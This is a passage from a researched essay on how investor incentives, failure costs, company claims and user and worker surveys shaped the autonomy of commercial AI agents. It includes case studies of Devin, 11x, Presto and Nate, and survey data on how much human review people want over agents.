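Watson and colleagues put the gross margin of ordinary subscription software at around 80% and that of AI products at 50% to 70%. In this example, a vendor could review a third of its tasks if it accepted a 60% margin, but it could not afford to review any if it wanted to match the margin of ordinary software.

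The margin also affects the fund's calculation. If a company with $1.5 billion in sales reviews every task, its gross profit is $300 million, and a buyer who pays $15 billion pays 50 times gross profit. If the company reviews one task in ten, its gross profit is $1.11 billion, and the same price is less than 14 times gross profit. A valuation of ten times sales therefore makes sense only if the buyer expects most of the review to disappear. An investor could reach that valuation without forming an opinion about human oversight.

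Investors do not insist on high margins from the beginning. Bessemer's *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch et al., 2025) uses data from the venture firm's portfolio to divide successful AI startups into two groups. Companies in the faster group averaged $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year, with gross margins of about 25%, though often negative. The slower group averaged $3 million, with margins of 60%. Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* explains investors' tolerance for such losses by calling growth "the primary hurdle for venture".

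Venture money can therefore pay for more human review than a company could afford from its own revenue. This counts against the idea that investors always push startups to remove human review. A startup with generous backers could have people review every task for several years, learn from the mistakes, and reduce the checking only when the agent improved.

Fast growth makes that harder, even when money is plentiful. A company with $40 million in yearly sales at $5 a task completes 8 million tasks. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, the $3 spent on each review buys six minutes. Reviewing every task would then take about 400 full-time people, and reviewing one in ten would take 40. Dholakia and colleagues report that companies in their faster group have about $1.1 million in revenue per employee, which implies a staff of around 35 for this one. The startup could hire contractors, but it would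 still have to find and train them as fast as its sales grew.

### Who pays for a mistake

Whether a vendor gains from cutting review depends on what failures cost it. In the example, going from reviewing every task to reviewing one in ten saves $2,700 per 1,000 tasks and lets 45 failures through. The vendor comes out ahead only if each failure costs it less than $60, which is the saving divided by the number of failures.

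The customer's loss may be much larger than the vendor's. Suppose each failure costs the customer $200 and the vendor refunds only the $5 fee. Per 1,000 tasks, the vendor pays $225 in refunds and keeps $2,475 of its saving, while its customers lose $8,775 after the refunds. With the same agent and error rate, a vendor that had to cover the whole loss would keep reviewing every task.

Refunds are usually a smaller threat than losing the customer. If a customer is worth $3,000 in future profit and one failure in fifty causes the customer to leave, each failure costs the vendor $60 on average. Customers are less likely to leave if they rarely discover errors or if switching vendors is difficult.

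Investors can put more pressure on startups to keep their customers in later rounds. Moore and Andrusko warn that rapid growth will not make up for low use or frequent cancellations once a company has a longer record, and Dholakia and colleagues say that the fastest-growing startups often struggle to keep their customers. Investors may therefore encourage a startup to remove human checks before its Series A, then penalize it for the resulting errors two years later. That gives founders a reason to care about reliability early, though a startup that fails to raise its next round will not survive long enough to benefit.

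Legal liability could restrain autopilots more than assistants, because a startup that sells finished legal work directly to a company has no lawyer customer to answer for the agent's mistakes. But the startup's contract may limit what it has to pay, and a young company may not have enough money to cover the harm from a serious error. Its investors can lose only what they put in. Broughman and Wansley argue more generally that people outside the bargain between founders and investors bear some of the risk and get nothing in return.

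Better models can also make it reasonable to cut review. If the failure rate in the example falls from 5% to 1%, the vendor gains from cutting review as long as each failure costs it less than $300. The vendor can also review only some tasks. Suppose the failure rate is still 5%, and the agent flags the 10% of tasks it is least certain about. If those contain half the failures, reviewing only them is cheaper than reviewing every task as long as each failure costs the vendor less than $108. A startup that employs fewer reviewers over time may therefore be responding to a better agent rather than to its investors. Investor pressure is a more convincing explanation when a startup cuts review even though its agent has not improved and mistakes remain expensive for its customers.

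## What did startups claim their agents could do alone, and did the claims hold?

Cognition, a startup founded in November 2023, launched a coding agent called Devin the following March. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), its chief executive wrote that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks that needed thousands of decisions and fix its own mistakes. Devin worked on its own computer with a code editor, a command line and a web browser. The company called it the "first fully autonomous AI software engineer", according to *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024). Wu also wrote, more cautiously, that Devin could complete tasks "for you to review". That fits the approver's role at L4, the level Feng and colleagues assigned to Devin a year later.

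Wu supported the claim with a score on SWE-bench, a test that asks an agent to fix real problems reported in open-source software. Devin was tested on a random quarter of the problems and fixed 13.86% of them without help. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told the model which files to change. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed on about six problems in seven. Few employers would let an engineer with that record work alone. The score and the job title appeared in the same post, so investors could compare them.

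Investors were not put off. Cognition had raised $21 million earlier in 2024 at a valuation of $350 million and had then turned down offers at $1 billion, Mollman reports. By the end of March it was discussing a valuation of up to $2 billion, with no real revenue. The venture firm Founders Fund, which had led the earlier round, soon led a $175 million investment at that valuation, according to the news site The Information. With so little revenue, investors were paying for what they had seen of the agent and what they expected it to become. The venture capitalist David Sacks liked the approach and predicted that Devin would "demo really well", but he said on a podcast that working in existing code would be much harder than starting new projects.

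One demonstration showed Devin doing a job from Upwork, a site where companies hire freelancers. Wu wrote that Cognition had tried Devin on real jobs there and that it could do them. In April, a programmer disputed this in a video on the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* explains that the client had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing AI models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin ran a model and wrote a report on the results, which was not what the client had asked for. One of the errors it fixed was in a file it had created. The Information reported that Devin also seemed to need more than six hours for a task that should have taken half an hour.

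Devin got unfamiliar software to run without help, which was impressive in 2024, but it did not do what the client wanted, so Wu's claim was false for the job in the video. Investment talks at a $2 billion valuation had begun before the dispute, and the investment went ahead at that valuation.

### Devin at work

Cognition made Devin generally available in December 2024. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes giving it ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin completed the simplest task and part of another. The test cost $212 in total.

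Answer.AI, which regularly tests AI programming tools, ran a longer trial of Devin and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin failed 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. The company listed every task, and sorting them by type shows where Devin had the most trouble.

| Type of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
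| Starting a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyzing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks on existing code, the weakness Sacks had expected. Its successes on other tasks were still useful. It moved data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of human attention, and one tester had it build a planet tracker entirely by sending messages from a phone.

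Devin's failures wasted more time because it worked autonomously. When a tester asked it to combine several applications in a way that the hosting service did not allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented nonexistent features of the service. Another tester worked through Devin's attempts at one feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work. They preferred Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, because they could correct it at each step.

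Twenty tasks from one team are too few to establish a general success rate, and at least three of the failures involved nbdev, a specialized programming tool that a typical customer would not use. But the two trials had similar results, and a Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents wrote in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* that Answer.AI's account immediately resonated.

The Liquid AI engineer kept using Devin and had come to like it by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after Four Months* (tuliren, 2025) calls $500 a month a good investment and compares Devin to having three to five interns. An engineer could not use more than about five such interns because someone had to finish the work, and Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex. This account describes a productive assistant, which helps explain how Cognition could sell a great deal of Devin before the agent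 could do what its launch had promised.

### From $350 million to $48 billion

Cognition's annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025, according to company figures in SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025). Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025) describes the funding round that followed as a sign of investor frenzy. Cognition announced its next round in *More Devins in More Places* (2026). Four months later, its valuation nearly doubled again, to $48 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026).

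| Date | Valuation | Yearly revenue, according to Cognition | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $350 million | Almost none | Not meaningful |
| April 2024 | $2 billion | Almost none | Not meaningful |
| September 2025 | $10.2 billion | $73 million (in June) | $140 |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | $53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | Close to $900 million | $53 |

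The $140 figure is too high, because Cognition bought the code editor Windsurf in July 2025 and the June revenue does not include it. The latest revenue figure also needs caution. Entrepreneur India's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Raises USD 2Bn at USD 48Bn Valuation* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose its basis. Investors who bought in at the $2 billion valuation in 2024 still made large paper gains. The valuation rose 24-fold in about two and a half years, though new shares will have diluted their stake. At ten times yearly sales, a $48 billion valuation would require $4.8 billion in sales, so investors in the latest round were still paying mostly for future growth.

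Cognition's revenue does not show how much work Devin does alone. It includes revenue from Windsurf, which programmers operate themselves. *Cognition*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, describes both subscriptions and usage charges. A team pays $80 a month, plus $40 for each developer with a full seat and more for heavy use. Before usage charges, a seat costs $480 a year, which looks much more like a software budget than a programmer's salary. Usage charges let Cognition earn more as customers delegate more work, even if they don't hire more programmers.

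Cognition also gave people more ways to intervene. Devin 2.0, released in April 2025, let programmers inspect the agent's work, edit its files and run tests. In June 2026 the company added a desktop program for managing several agents, with an editor for making changes by hand. Over the same period, it built features that let Devin start work with less human prompting, either on a schedule or by investigating incoming bug reports. In an interview for Every's *How Cognition Built the World's First Coding Agent Before Claude Code*, Wu said that until agents could "handle everything", engineers would want both agents and tools that help them write code.

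Wu went further in May 2026, telling TechCrunch that Cognition had "never thought of this as replacing humans", according to Hong, a reporter at the Korean outlet DigitalToday. The launch post partly supports this, since it called Devin a "teammate" and predicted that engineers would have more time for interesting problems. But Cognition also advertised Devin as a "fully autonomous" engineer, which could predictably lead customers and investors to think about saving on engineers' salaries.

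Devin did improve. *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, Cognition's own review of Devin's first 18 months, published by its business partner WWT, reports that programmers accepted Devin's proposed changes at twice the rate of a year earlier. In May 2026 Cognition said Devin committed 89% of the code its engineers added to their projects, and other agents committed the rest. That figure doesn't measure how closely the engineers directed and checked the work, and they presumably know Devin better than any customer does. Even so, it is far beyond anything Answer.AI saw 16 months earlier.

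Whether the original claim was false or premature depends on what "fully autonomous" means. The claim was true in 2024 if the term means that an agent can keep working without asking for help, and that ability led Devin to spend a day on an impossible task. If the term means that a customer can rely on the agent to do an engineer's job alone, the claim was false at launch, as Cognition's own test score indicated, and still false when Answer.AI ran its trial. It was also premature in this sense, because better models later brought Devin closer to doing the job alone. Better models could not make the Upwork claim true, because the client had asked for something other than what Devin delivered.

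Sacra attributes much of Devin's progress to better underlying models. Cognition uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and builds its own by further training open-source ones. The case supports two of the possible causes of greater autonomy. Better models best explain what Devin could eventually do, while investors rewarded the promise about two years before Cognition reported $492 million in revenue. The investors may have had no part in wording the launch announcement, but other founders could see that a startup with almost no revenue had become nearly six times as valuable within weeks of announcing an autonomous worker.

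### Agents sold as sales staff

11x, founded in 2022, sells an agent that does the work of a sales development representative, who finds potential customers and arranges meetings with them. Pavilion's *The 11x Fraud vs. the AI SDR Future* quotes its founder, Hasan Sukkar, as saying that people want "an actual AI rep that delivers outcomes" instead of tools for human reps. Sukkar also said that each new digital worker would replace the work of 11 full-time employees, according to Salesmotion's *When AI SDR Claims Don't Hold Up*. Salesmotion sells software to sales teams, so it stands to gain if customers doubt other vendors.

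11x raised $74 million in 2024 from investors including Benchmark and a16z, according to OnlyCFO's *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*. Sarah Tavel of Benchmark had advised founders to sell work instead of software, and Alex Rampell of a16z had compared the labor market with the software market. 11x fit their arguments closely because it sold the work of a well-defined occupation and its founder measured the product in employees.

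In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that 11x had displayed on its website the logos of companies that were not its customers, such as ZoomInfo and Airtable. 11x said the logos had stayed up through human error. TechCrunch also reported that the startup counted a full year's revenue from customers who had used a contract clause to leave after three months. 11x said that it reported contracted recurring revenue and that its investors knew this. Former employees told TechCrunch that 70% to 80% of customers left.

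A cancellation rate that high would make contracted revenue very misleading. Suppose 100 customers sign one-year contracts for $50,000 each, and 75 of them leave after three months. The contracts add up to $5 million a year, but the remaining customers will pay only $1.25 million. A startup that still counts all the contracts would appear four times as large as it is. Its investors may understand the definition, but customers and job applicants who see only the headline number probably don't.

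These are allegations by journalists and former employees, not legal findings, despite the word "fraud" in Pavilion's headline. OnlyCFO considered poor processes and loose definitions as another explanation. The reporting offers little evidence on whether the agent could work alone. Customers who leave after three months have probably not replaced 11 employees with it, but they might also leave because of its price or because few people answer sales emails from anyone. 11x has since changed its chief executive. The new one, Jain (2026), writes in *I showed a16z our entire agent stack* that its agents are generating hundreds of millions of dollars in pipeline for customers. Pipeline means sales a company hopes to make, so the figure does not show how many deals the agents helped to close.

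Artisan, another startup that sells a sales agent, promised to replace workers even more bluntly. In late 2024 it put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, later said the company did not really want people to stop hiring humans and had used the slogan to get attention. Artisan was hiring people itself. The slogan is therefore poor evidence of what its agent could do, but it shows that the company expected a claim about replacing workers to help it stand out.

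### People behind the software

Slogans are often too vague to prove false. US authorities have had more success with companies that made specific statements about automation.

Presto sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors. Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it had said that its product eliminated "human order taking". But in the first version that used Presto's own technology, the software turned the customer's speech into text, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India used the text to enter every order, and the software read back a confirmation. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, needed a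 person to enter about 70% of orders.

Presto had also told investors that the system worked without intervention more than 95% of the time. The figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that Presto was quoting such figures "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". When the company explained its measure that December, it also disclosed that its own technology averaged 85%.

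A restaurant might not have minded, because it was paying for someone or something outside the building to take its orders, and it got that. Investors had more reason to care, because a system that needs a worker for every order becomes more expensive to run as sales grow. The SEC found that Presto had been presenting itself as a technology company with great potential in a large market. Presto went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, in a deal that raised about $55.5 million from investors. Its case therefore shows public-market investors rewarding the appearance of autonomy, and is weaker evidence about venture capital.

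The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but, after considering the company's financial condition, did not fine it. By then, Presto had announced a version called Pure AI that it described as "autonomous, without humans-in-the-loop", according to Restaurant Dive. Presto was still using "autonomous" for a system that needed restaurant staff to step in when it could not complete an order.

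The case of the shopping startup Nate involves venture capital more directly, but the allegations remain unproven. Nate's app offered to complete purchases on any shopping site with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger had told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention" except in unusual cases. The prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The SEC filed a civil case the same month, alleging that Saniger raised more than $42 million by misleading investors this way (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal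 charges that December (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

Most of the alleged false statements appeared in presentations, marketing materials and emails to venture firms, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025). If the allegations are true, Saniger expected venture capitalists to pay more for software that needed no people. Prosecutors say that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and repeated the claims when investors checked the company. They do not suggest that the investors wanted to be deceived. Journalists had already reported in 2022 that Nate used human labor, according to Fortune (2025).

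The SEC's allegations about Nate cover 2019 to 2022, before investors began writing that customers would pay for AI agents out of their labor budgets, so that thesis cannot explain what happened at Nate. Investors already liked companies that could grow without hiring, and the thesis added the prospect of a larger market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, sued Air AI in August 2025 over promises the company made to customers. According to the FTC, Air AI claimed that its conversational AI could replace human customer service representatives. In its complaint, the FTC also quotes a claim that the agent had "infinite memory" and could act on its own across more than 5,000 applications, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports. Air AI sold small businesses and entrepreneurs access to the software, business coaching and licenses to resell its services. The FTC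 alleged that the company had misrepresented how well these worked, how much money buyers would make and whether they could get refunds.

Air AI agreed to settle in March 2026. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. They must pay $50,000 and may no longer sell business opportunities. The FTC's settlement announcement focuses on money taken from customers and does not mention venture investors. Evidently, a company can have a strong motive to promise autonomous workers even when its money comes from customers.

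The FTC filed and resolved two other cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026, against Growth Cave and Workado, according to DLA Piper (2026). The allegations against Growth Cave again included false statements to consumers about what its AI software did. These few cases cannot show how common false claims of autonomy are, because authorities tend to act only when they can prove that a specific statement was untrue.

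### Old products with a new name

A vendor can exaggerate its product's autonomy without hiding any workers, by selling something less capable, such as a chatbot or a scripted workflow, as an autonomous agent. This is called agent washing. The term can also cover hidden human work, but in June 2025 the research company Gartner used it for vendors that had renamed existing products without adding much ability to act. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling agentic AI were real, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). That is less than 7% if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

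Gartner's estimate of about 130 real agent vendors depends on how it distinguishes an agent from an assistant, and researchers disagree about that distinction. Gartner also sells advice to companies that buy technology, so it benefits if they find vendors hard to judge. The estimate is better evidence of widespread relabeling than of the number of real vendors.

Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. It is too early to tell whether this was right. Gartner analyst Verma gave another reason in The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, saying that models were not mature enough to achieve complex business goals on their own. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, which weakens that reason but does not address the costs. A cancelled project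 would not prove agent washing, since a company may abandon a real agent that is too expensive or that its staff don't use.

Venture capital cannot be the only cause of agent washing. Gartner's examples include robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed scripts to do office tasks. The established companies that had sold it for years did not need to impress venture funds, but their customers were asking about agents and their competitors claimed to have them.

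Devin wasn't agent washing, because it did plan and work through long tasks, although it usually failed at them. A buyer who tries a product on a few unfamiliar tasks will often detect a renamed chatbot. The same trial may not reveal hidden workers, who can do the tasks well, or the unreliability of an agent like Devin in 2024, which might succeed at the first two tasks and fail at most of the next eighteen, as it did for Answer.AI.

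## Did users and buyers ask for full autonomy?

Customer demand alone could explain greater autonomy, but an agent's buyers and its users are often different people. An accountant who uses an agent to close a company's books has a job and a professional reputation to protect. The executive who buys the agent cares about its cost and wants correct books, but will probably never operate it. Someone who uses an agent to plan a holiday is both buyer and user, and suffers the consequences of a bad booking.

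The seller of an autopilot deals with the executive rather than the accountant. Bek advised founders to start with work that companies already outsource, where the accountant works for another firm and has no say at all in the purchase. Workers could therefore oppose full autonomy while autopilots sold well.

Workers who stay may also have to answer for a system they didn't choose. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bankers and loan officers had to explain to customers why software had approved or refused their loans. Many of these systems are older and simpler than today's agents, but the bankers would be in the same position with a newer one.

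### What workers wanted

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what workers want from AI agents. Between January and May 2025, the researchers built WORKBank, a Stanford database, by asking 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own work that can be done on a computer. They also had 52 AI experts judge how well agents could do each task at the time.

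Workers first thought about how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

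This is a fairly weak endorsement. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or higher, even though workers were told to assume the AI could do the whole job. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the workers in an occupation answered 5 and the other half 2, the task would score 3.5, and a startup could still find many willing users. In the arts, design and media, just 17.1% of tasks scored above 3, and several people said they wanted help with project management or research but would do the creative work themselves.

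Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration with AI a task would need to be done effectively. The middle answer, which they describe as an equal partnership, was the most common in 47 of the 104 occupations. They treat these answers as workers' preferences, but the question was about what the task needed. A worker who doubted AI's accuracy would have said the task needed more human involvement, and might say it needs less now that models are better. Distrust of AI's accuracy or ability was the leading concern among workers who spoke negatively about AI.

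Workers wanted a larger human role than the experts considered technically necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and a smaller one on about a quarter. The experts judged that agents could handle most of a computer programmer's tasks entirely on their own.

Programmers were more reluctant to give up control, even at a company that sells AI coding tools. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the most autonomy each answer would allow. In 74% of answers, developers wanted AI to have no role, to make suggestions only, or to do work that would take effect only after a person approved it. Another 10% would let AI go ahead unless a person stopped it, and 16% accepted full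 automation.

The survey may understate developers' tolerance for autonomy, since it invited everyone to name something AI should not do. Even so, the answers varied with the work, and developers gave AI the most freedom in testing and security checks and the least in mentoring, communication and design. Developers were less willing to let AI produce the work at all when they felt more accountable for the task, and those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision.

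Experience with AI had the opposite association. An increase of one standard deviation in a developer's AI experience went with 29% higher odds of accepting work that needed no approval. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed developers only once, so they can't tell whether experience made people more trusting or whether trusting people used AI more.

Outside software, SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work. 17% thought AI could run on its own with minimal human involvement, while 70% said it was reliable only with light review or dedicated human oversight. The survey was commissioned by Connext Global, an outsourcing company that benefits if employers think AI needs people to check it. Still, the result is consistent with the two academic studies, which found that most workers wanted an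 assistant.

### Startups and unwanted tasks

Shao and colleagues also compared the tasks workers wanted automated with the products of companies that Y Combinator had funded. A language model read each company's description on the Y Combinator website and matched it to one or more tasks its product might do. In 41.0% of these matches, the task was one that workers had little desire to automate. This looks like evidence that investors pushed agents into work where workers didn't much want them.

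Y Combinator's companies were spread about evenly across tasks. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between tasks that workers wanted to automate and tasks that they didn't, or between tasks that the experts thought AI could do and tasks they thought it couldn't. The result would have looked much the same if Y Combinator had picked startups without regard for workers' wishes. If it had preferred unwanted automation, more companies would have been working on the tasks workers didn't want to automate.

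The matches also don't show how autonomous the products were. A code editor that suggests the next line and an agent that replaces the programmer could both match the same programming task. A worker who doesn't want AI to do a task completely might still be happy with a tool that helps with it. So the comparison shows only that the startups were poorly aimed at what workers wanted, as you would expect if they were selling to executives.

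Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis, but venture capital is at most one of several reasons. Research papers on agents also clustered in computing, and researchers don't need a large market to publish a paper. People who chose AI tools for themselves showed a similar bias. The ten occupations with the strongest wish for automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use in December 2024 and January 2025, although some of those occupations may employ few people.

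### What buyers wanted

Executives trust AI more than their employees do. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI, by the research company Charter. Among executives, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, said that AI is good at executive summaries but less good at the specific problems that employees more often face. The survey did not measure whether respondents would let an agent work alone.

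TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, surveyed executives and IT decision-makers about letting AI make decisions without human oversight. According to IT Pro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*, more than 60% of executives would trust AI to do this, compared with 40% of IT decision-makers overall and 30% of IT decision-makers in the UK. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports a similar divide in another survey, where people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI. A startup may therefore find that the chief executive is enthusiastic about its agent but the IT department, which has to connect it to the company's systems, is not.

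Surveys that asked about actual use, or about important work, found less enthusiasm for full autonomy. In a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems, 6% fully trusted agents to run essential processes from end to end (Fortune, 2025). A 2026 survey of AI engineering by the software companies Notion and Vercel and the venture firm Amplify Partners found that far more teams let agents change data with a person in the loop than without one (eWeek, *85% Reject an AI Boss*).

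Other 2026 surveys show many companies giving agents some independence. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) and Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) report survey results from senior leaders. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of decision-makers, and Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026) covers a survey of organizations that already use autonomous agents.

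| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Over 600 technology leaders | 6% fully trust agents with essential processes from end to end |
| eWeek | Teams that use agents, from 1,053 survey responses | 25% let agents change data with full autonomy; 65% only with a human in the loop |
| EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions |
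| Zapier | Executives | 45% limit human oversight to high-stakes work or have none |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | Over half say their AI can act on its own |
| Plumb | Organizations that deploy autonomous agents | 56% allow some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year |
| IT Pro | Executives | Over 60% would trust AI to decide without human oversight |

The results range from 6% to more than 60% mainly because the questions differ. Letting an agent make some changes without review is a much smaller step than trusting it with an essential process, and a company that says its AI can act alone may rarely let it do so. The table therefore can't show a trend from 2025 to 2026. Plumb reports a fall from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, but that is a very large change for a single month and may partly reflect a difference in who answered.

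Many of the sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results. Zapier and Workato sell automation, and the consultancy EY, which worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 leaders, advises companies on controlling AI. EY's survey found that only 6% of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. That finding is good for EY's business, though it is consistent with Pogorelec's figure of 87% who want better controls.

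The Workato survey best separates demand for agents from demand for autonomy. Of the technology leaders surveyed, 86% said their companies would invest more in agents over the next two years, but only 6% fully trusted agents with essential processes. Another 43% trusted them only with routine operational tasks, and 39% limited them to supervised uses or complex work outside the core business. A startup could have sold agents to most of these companies without promising that the agents could work unsupervised. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Agent use had risen sharply in a year, but most organizations still limited the agents' autonomy.

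Buyers of finished work may not care about autonomy. If Pilot's software closed a company's monthly books without an accountant checking them, the owner would benefit only if that made the service cheaper, faster or better. The owner might be just as happy if accountants they never saw reviewed the work, so the wish to remove those reviewers may come mainly from the startup and its investors.

### People choosing for themselves

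Individuals give clearer evidence of demand, because nobody else decides how much freedom their agent gets. In a global survey, EY (2026) found that 16% of people had used AI in the previous six months that acted for them without human intervention, and 10% had used agents to buy products. When asked about the future, 36% said they would prefer AI to apply discounts at checkout automatically, and 34% would have it contact customer service to fix a problem. Few people enjoy these errands, and a mistake would usually do little harm.

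*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) studied a wider range of tasks. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each saw nine scenarios, such as booking travel, managing money and coping with emotional distress. As in WORKBank, they rated how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. They wanted to delegate more in communication and travel, and less in health and professional work. People who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted less.

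Anyone who wanted at least a little automation also described how the AI should do the task. In 66.2% of the usable answers, people asked for help, suggestions or collaboration, and in 48.0% they asked the AI to act for them or produce the finished result, so at least 14% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or keeps the final decision.

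The evidence that people wanted control over the AI is less clear than the evidence that they wanted to be involved. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did. People may have assumed they could step in, or may not have thought about it until something went wrong.

People's views of imaginary agents may also change when they use a real one. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) first reviewed 102 products marketed to the public as AI agents. Sellers promised that the products would operate other software for the user, create things such as slides and websites, or do research and give advice. The researchers then watched 31 people who had never used an agent try Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Each person did two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000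 on personal or professional development.

Most people completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were simple and doable, and many were impressed. One was amazed that an agent had done research and made slides that "would've taken me weeks to put together." But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and the researchers identified five barriers:

- People did not know what the agents could do or how much detail to give them, so the first instruction felt like a gamble.
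- The agents expected trust before they had earned it. They needed people to sign in to personal accounts, and one person complained that an agent had chosen a hotel room without asking about beds or the view.
- The agents did not adapt to how people liked to work. Some people wanted to shape every slide, while others were happy to receive a finished set, and small corrections were hard to make.
- Following an agent's progress took effort, because important steps were buried in long logs.
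- The agents were poor at judging their own work. Operator sometimes froze without an error message, and Manus invented courses that did not exist.

People differed in how much independence they wanted agents to have. One asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails." Another complained when Operator needed help signing in to Google Slides: "you're throwing the job back at me." Some wanted regular updates, while others wanted only the result.

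Comparing the two products gives a rough test of whether people preferred the more autonomous one. Feng and colleagues had placed Operator at L2, where the user works alongside the agent, and Manus at L4, where the user mostly approves its work. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator scored higher for holiday planning, 88.8 to 78.0. Manus scored higher for slides, 90.6 to 69.8, partly because slide-making websites often blocked Operator. The scores for the $2,000 budget were too close to tell which product did better. Each average came from just 9 to 13 people, and the products differed in more than autonomy, but the scores don't suggest that people generally preferred the more autonomous agent.

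### What changes with experience

Shome and colleagues studied beginners, and people may want more autonomy once they know what an agent can do. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%.

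People had to turn approvals off themselves, so this shows real demand for autonomy and is stronger evidence than any survey answer. But the experienced users were unusual. The data covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day. People who didn't trust the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions. Even these experienced users kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

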